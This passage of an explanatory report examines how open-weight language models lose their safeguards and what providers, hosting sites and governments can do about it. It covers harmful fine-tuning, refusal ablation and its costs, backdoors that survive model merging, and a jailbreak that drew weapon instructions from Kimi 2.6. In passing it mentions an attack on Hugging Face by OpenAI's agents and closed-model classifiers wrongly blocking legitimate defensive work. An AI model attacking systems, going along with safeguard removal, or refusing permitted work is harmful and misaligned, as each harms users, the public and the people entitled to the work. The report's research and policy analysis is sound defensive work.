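A provider can also prepare its model before any customer trains it. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the model's activations for safety examples, and more so as the share of harmful data grows. A method called Vaccine trains the model to keep these activations steadier. Harmful fine-tuning still shifted them, but less than in an ordinary model.

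None of these measures is enough on its own for a provider worried about deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues tested defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also varied with the model's design and earlier safety training, so a defence that worked on one provider's model may not work on another's.

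### Checks before adopting another model

Someone who downloads a model has no control over how its publisher trained it, so the most useful precaution is to repeat the safety tests after every merge and every round of fine-tuning. This would catch models that look safe but become dangerous when merged or trained on mathematics. Like the provider's tests, it would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries.

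Finding a backdoor is much harder without knowing its trigger. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem in image classifiers in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*. They merged two models that contained backdoors with four clean ones. Even with the best existing merging method, the backdoors worked more than 70 percent of the time on the affected tasks and made some of the clean models' tasks less secure. This result is worse than in the BadMerging experiments, where merging defeated most ordinary backdoors. But the two teams used different backdoors, and a third of the models merged by Yang, Tang and colleagues were malicious.

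Yang and colleagues' defence searches for small changes to a picture that make the model misbehave, on the assumption that these will resemble the unknown trigger. It then finds the weights that respond most strongly to those changes and resets them to their values in the base model. This reduced the backdoors' success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. A backdoor that works 70 percent of the time would still work 60 percent of the time after a 10-point reduction. A trigger in a language model could also be a topic or a choice of language, which may be harder to imitate than a mark on a picture.

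A record of a model's ancestry lists its base model, the datasets used to fine-tune it, and any models merged into it. If someone later finds a flaw in one of these, users will know to replace or retest the model. But the record is incomplete if a publisher leaves out a change, and it can't reveal a flaw nobody has found yet.

Watermarks can help to check where a model came from. A developer can train a model to give an unusual response that identifies it, or add a faint pattern to its weights. Casper and colleagues report that developers still struggle to make these marks hard to notice and hard to remove. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model's origin, not whether someone had since removed its refusals.

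Hidden traits rarely pass between models built on different base models, so people who train a model on another's answers can choose a teacher with a different base. This would not keep out harmful content that is visible in the answers. It also requires an accurate record of which base each model came from, since two models with different names may have started from the same weights.

### What a successful attack costs

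Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in an open-weight model. It is therefore more useful to ask how much fine-tuning and data an attacker needs to defeat a defence than whether the defence can fail.

Suppose one model's safeguard fails after 50 training steps and another's after 10,000. The attacker rents two graphics processors for $3 an hour each, and every step takes six seconds, about the same as in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks. The first attack takes five minutes and costs 50 cents, while the second takes almost 17 hours and costs $100. The second safeguard is 200 times as expensive to remove, but $100 will stop few people who are seriously planning an attack.

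Computing is only part of the cost. Suppose the first attack needs ten examples, which the attacker can write in an hour, while the second needs hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text, which take a month to collect and clean. The month is probably a greater obstacle than the $100. Some runs also fail, so the average cost of success is roughly:

preparation + (cost of one run ÷ chance that a run succeeds)

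If the second attack works one time in five, the attacker will need five runs on average, at a total computing cost of about $500, but will have to collect the text only once. A safeguard that defeats most attempts may therefore add little protection. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for suitable data is a serious obstacle in practice. They also warn that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

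A safeguard's protection depends on the easiest attack that defeats it. If the second model gives the same help when its user pastes in a textbook chapter, most attackers will do that, and the 10,000 steps overstate its protection. Once one attacker publishes the altered model, everyone else can also use it at almost no cost. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove could still be valuable, because fewer people could afford to be the first to remove it and it might take them longer.

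Some researchers already measure how much training it takes to undo a defence. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to recover medical knowledge, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measures the computation needed to restore abilities that filtering removed. These figures complement the safety gap in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which measures how much dangerous capability an attacker gains but not how much data or computation the attack takes.

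Qi and colleagues compare this with how laboratories rate safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows which tools and how much time the rating covers, though someone with better tools or more time might still open the safe. A similar rating for the models in *Deep Ignorance* would be that they withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, by a team with two graphics processors, as long as nobody also supplied the answers in the prompt.

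## What can developers, hosting sites and governments do after release?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do very little about how they use them, so the decisions that matter most come before release. A hosting site can delete its own copy of an uncensored model, and a company that runs models for customers can screen requests and close accounts. Governments can regulate all of these businesses. But the European Union's rules for developers leave out nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals, and the main American proposals had not been adopted as of November 2026.

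### Testing and staging a release

In 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that this covers only the released version, which an attacker can change. OpenAI instead tested whether attackers could fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model to reach the company's "High" level of risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that attackers could not do this, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The company also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already did about as well.

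The worst-case work also exposed a weak safeguard. OpenAI had cut some of the biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half. To see whether this had made any difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Once the team had trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology, which a developer who measured only refusals would have missed.

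Thinking Machines published much less about its similar test in 2026, giving the conclusion but no scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is detailed, but Meta judged Muse Spark safe enough for its Meta AI service partly because of safeguards in the service, which a downloaded model would not have. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that can run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The relevant evidence for a release like that is how the models behave without any safeguards.

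Such testing is still mostly up to the developer. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions a company intends to use as its models improve. A framework helps against safeguard removal only if the tests include altered versions of the model.

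A developer can also release a model in stages, first as a hosted service and later as a download. Casper and colleagues favour this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls every copy. Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3, whether or not safety was the reason. According to UK AISI / CAISI, it released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes tested the model before the weights came out and found it well behind the best closed models at hacking, which gave Moonshot no strong reason to stop. Eleven days is very little time to notice misuse, correct the model and test it again. Staged release protects the public only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the download.

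Finally, a developer can attach a licence to the weights, as TechInformed reports Moonshot did with a custom one for Kimi K3. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but enforcing it means finding whoever broke it and going to court. Licences therefore work reasonably well on companies, which can be identified and have assets, but poorly on somebody who runs an altered copy at home.

### What model-sharing sites remove

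Hugging Face's rules mostly concern harmful material and what a model might produce. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks websites' terms, lists absolute bans on sexual material involving minors and on anything illegal. Before uploading something that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

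None of the rules in this summary forbids a model only because it no longer refuses requests. A strict reading of the duty to reduce risk could cover many uncensored models, since a model that answers everything will also write terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face doesn't seem to read the duty that way. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the site listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" in October 2026.

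The best evidence about enforcement comes from image generators. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, in clear breach of the site's policies. When the journalists sent Hugging Face links to these models, it removed some but not all of them, which suggests that it relied at least partly on complaints. Complaints are a weak way to police uncensored language models, because these models rarely have an identifiable victim who would look for them and report them.

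Removal can also prompt people to make copies. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders short notice before deleting the models. Users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them. The warning was fair to the uploaders, but it also gave everyone time to make copies. A site has a better chance of getting rid of a model if it acts soon after the upload and without notice.

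Deleting uncensored models has a limited effect while the ordinary versions stay online, because somebody can make a new uncensored model from them within minutes. Weidmann, who wrote the automated ablation tool, is working to keep it available in case sites take the models down, according to the NPR story that WXXI News republished. Removal would still make uncensored models harder for a casual user to find. To judge whether removal is worthwhile, a site would need to know how many people give up when their first search fails, but nobody seems to have measured this.

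Code-sharing sites have a different problem, because a program for testing security may be identical to one for breaking in. Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub therefore judges a project in context, including its marketing, its instructions, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give. This should catch projects that advertise a prohibited use, but an author who calls the same program a research tool has a better chance of keeping it online.

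### Companies that run models for customers

A company that runs a model on its own computers keeps most of the control it would lose by releasing the model for download. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, as CBS News reports.

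Hosts of open-weight models could do the same, and a lot of traffic passes through them. OpenRouter, an American service that directs requests to different models, sent 60 percent of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The figure covers only one service and excludes people who run models privately, which those with something to hide are more likely to do.

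The hosts also have little commercial reason to be strict. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer the same open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A host that adds identity checks and filters has to pay for them, and its customers can move to a cheaper host that has neither. The start-up selling an ablated GLM-5.3 had no robust identity checks when it opened.

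Hugging Face also runs models itself through Spaces, where visitors can use them in a web browser. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, a study of tools that can make intimate images of people without their consent, reported almost no safeguards on Spaces. This is a more serious criticism than that Hugging Face fails to delete every harmful file, because a company that runs a model can filter requests as they arrive.

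#### Does hosted fine-tuning make closed models just as risky?

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. It relied on a 2023 experiment in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to override many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The brief advised policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risk.

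The experiment is good evidence that an attack on a closed model could be as cheap as one on an open model. It is weaker evidence about what happens after the attack, because the provider of the fine-tuning service still has the only copy of the altered model and can test it, monitor its use and switch it off. Customers also can't ablate refusals, because they never receive the weights. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service, so the comparison applies to fewer closed models now than in 2024. The policy advice makes sense for hosted models of both kinds, but nobody can oversee the use of a model on a private laptop.

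### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops it and first offers it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's July guidelines (2025), a developer who uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face is the provider, and the site is not. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

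Open-source models get some exemptions, but not if they pose a "systemic risk", meaning that they match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. These are the main duties:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
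| Keep technical records for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can show that it meets its duties by following a voluntary code of practice, or can argue that other measures are adequate.

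Under the guidelines, a developer may try to show that a very large model poses no systemic risk, but it can't cite precautions it has taken or plans to take. Trained refusals therefore can't exempt a model from the stricter duties, which is sensible given the evidence that people can easily remove the refusals.

To count as open source, a model must be free to use, change and share. A licence does not qualify if it limits commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and the developer may verify who is downloading the model. A developer can also exclude the EU from its licence, in which case a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider instead of the developer.

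#### When a modifier becomes the provider

In principle, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission proposes asking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

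If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion tokens, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, and fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights. Someone who trains all the weights on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, ten times over, uses 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of the threshold, and refusal ablation uses no training.

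The test therefore misses safeguard removal almost completely, although removing refusals from a model with dangerous knowledge could well change its systemic risk. The Commission uses computation to judge how much a model has changed, which is reasonable for new skills but not for refusals. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and says its approach may change. The test is only indicative, and the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

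This may not leave a gap in the law. The Commission makes some modifiers responsible because the original developer couldn't have foreseen such a large change in risk. But every developer can foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals, so by the same reasoning, the original developer should include that in its own risk assessment, at least for a model with systemic risk. For smaller open-source models, these rules don't require either the developer or the modifier to test for it.

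### Action in the United States

In late April 2026, a University of Nebraska at Omaha research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated ablated models to members of the House of Representatives. According to WXXI News, Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that people could use this kind of software to manipulate others, destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction.

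In July a bipartisan group proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make leading AI companies build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) links the bill to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Such a switch could stop a model on the company's own servers, but not copies that other people had downloaded, unless developers could build a switch into the weights that users couldn't remove. The record of tamper-resistant training gives little reason to expect that.

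By November, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China had published a report on why American companies depend on Chinese open-weight models. Uren writes that it recommends building up American alternatives, along with chip controls and action against distillation. He finds it vague about specific security risks, since its warning that models may contain problems ordinary tests can't detect applies to models from any country.

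The midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, but it isn't yet clear what AI laws they will pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may move faster. California already has transparency requirements for developers of the most advanced models, and in September 2026 Stanford HAI published advice to the state on how to implement them. Such requirements could help if they made developers publish tests of altered models, but they wouldn't give the state any control over weights already in circulation.

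### The argument over access

People arguing about open models often have different questions in mind: whether developers should publish powerful weights at all, or whether people should be free to share versions without refusals. As long as the weights are public, sharing altered versions makes less difference than it seems to, because removing refusals takes so few resources.

The main argument for caution is that nobody can recall weights after release, so developers have to evaluate a model before releasing it. There is strong evidence that copies remain available after the original is deleted, and OpenAI has shown that a developer can test a model with its refusals removed before deciding whether to release it. But the argument doesn't establish how much danger should prevent a release. It also doesn't constrain a developer who disagrees, and a rule in one country doesn't stop people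 from downloading models from another.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry distinct risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets people find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face's experience supports the first argument. When the company investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it switched to open-weight models. CBS News doesn't say that those models had their refusals removed, so the case supports open weights more than it supports uncensored models.

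In September 2026, the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons without changing its weights. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot and said it had received no reply by the time CBS News ran the story. Even if Moonshot had released a corrected model, people could have kept using the old one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter a few days later. He doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. The research on refusals gives both sides some support. Almost everything researchers know about how refusals work comes from experiments on open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the same experiments produced refusal ablation.

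Weidmann objects to a very small number of companies deciding what people may ask. He also told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". He is right that some organisations have such models. For the gpt-oss tests, OpenAI used a version of its closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. Companies' restrictions also sometimes obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered.

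His conclusion is weaker, because refusals are only a small part of what separates an individual from a powerful organisation. Even with its refusals removed, a model on a home computer is much less capable than the best closed models. Equal access is also a poor principle for knowledge that lets one person harm thousands, since the victims gain nothing from being able to do the same. The principle is more persuasive for subjects such as politics or sex, where refusals mainly protect the company's reputation or enforce its taste.

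Commercial interests complicate the debate. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people at the leading American companies sincerely hold their views on safety, but that these companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Defenders of open models have commercial interests too. Mark Zuckerberg published his criticism of American restrictions, which he says benefit foreign companies, on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer.

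The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and still safe enough to release. The evaluators would also have to test each model with its refusals removed, because people could remove them the day the model came out.
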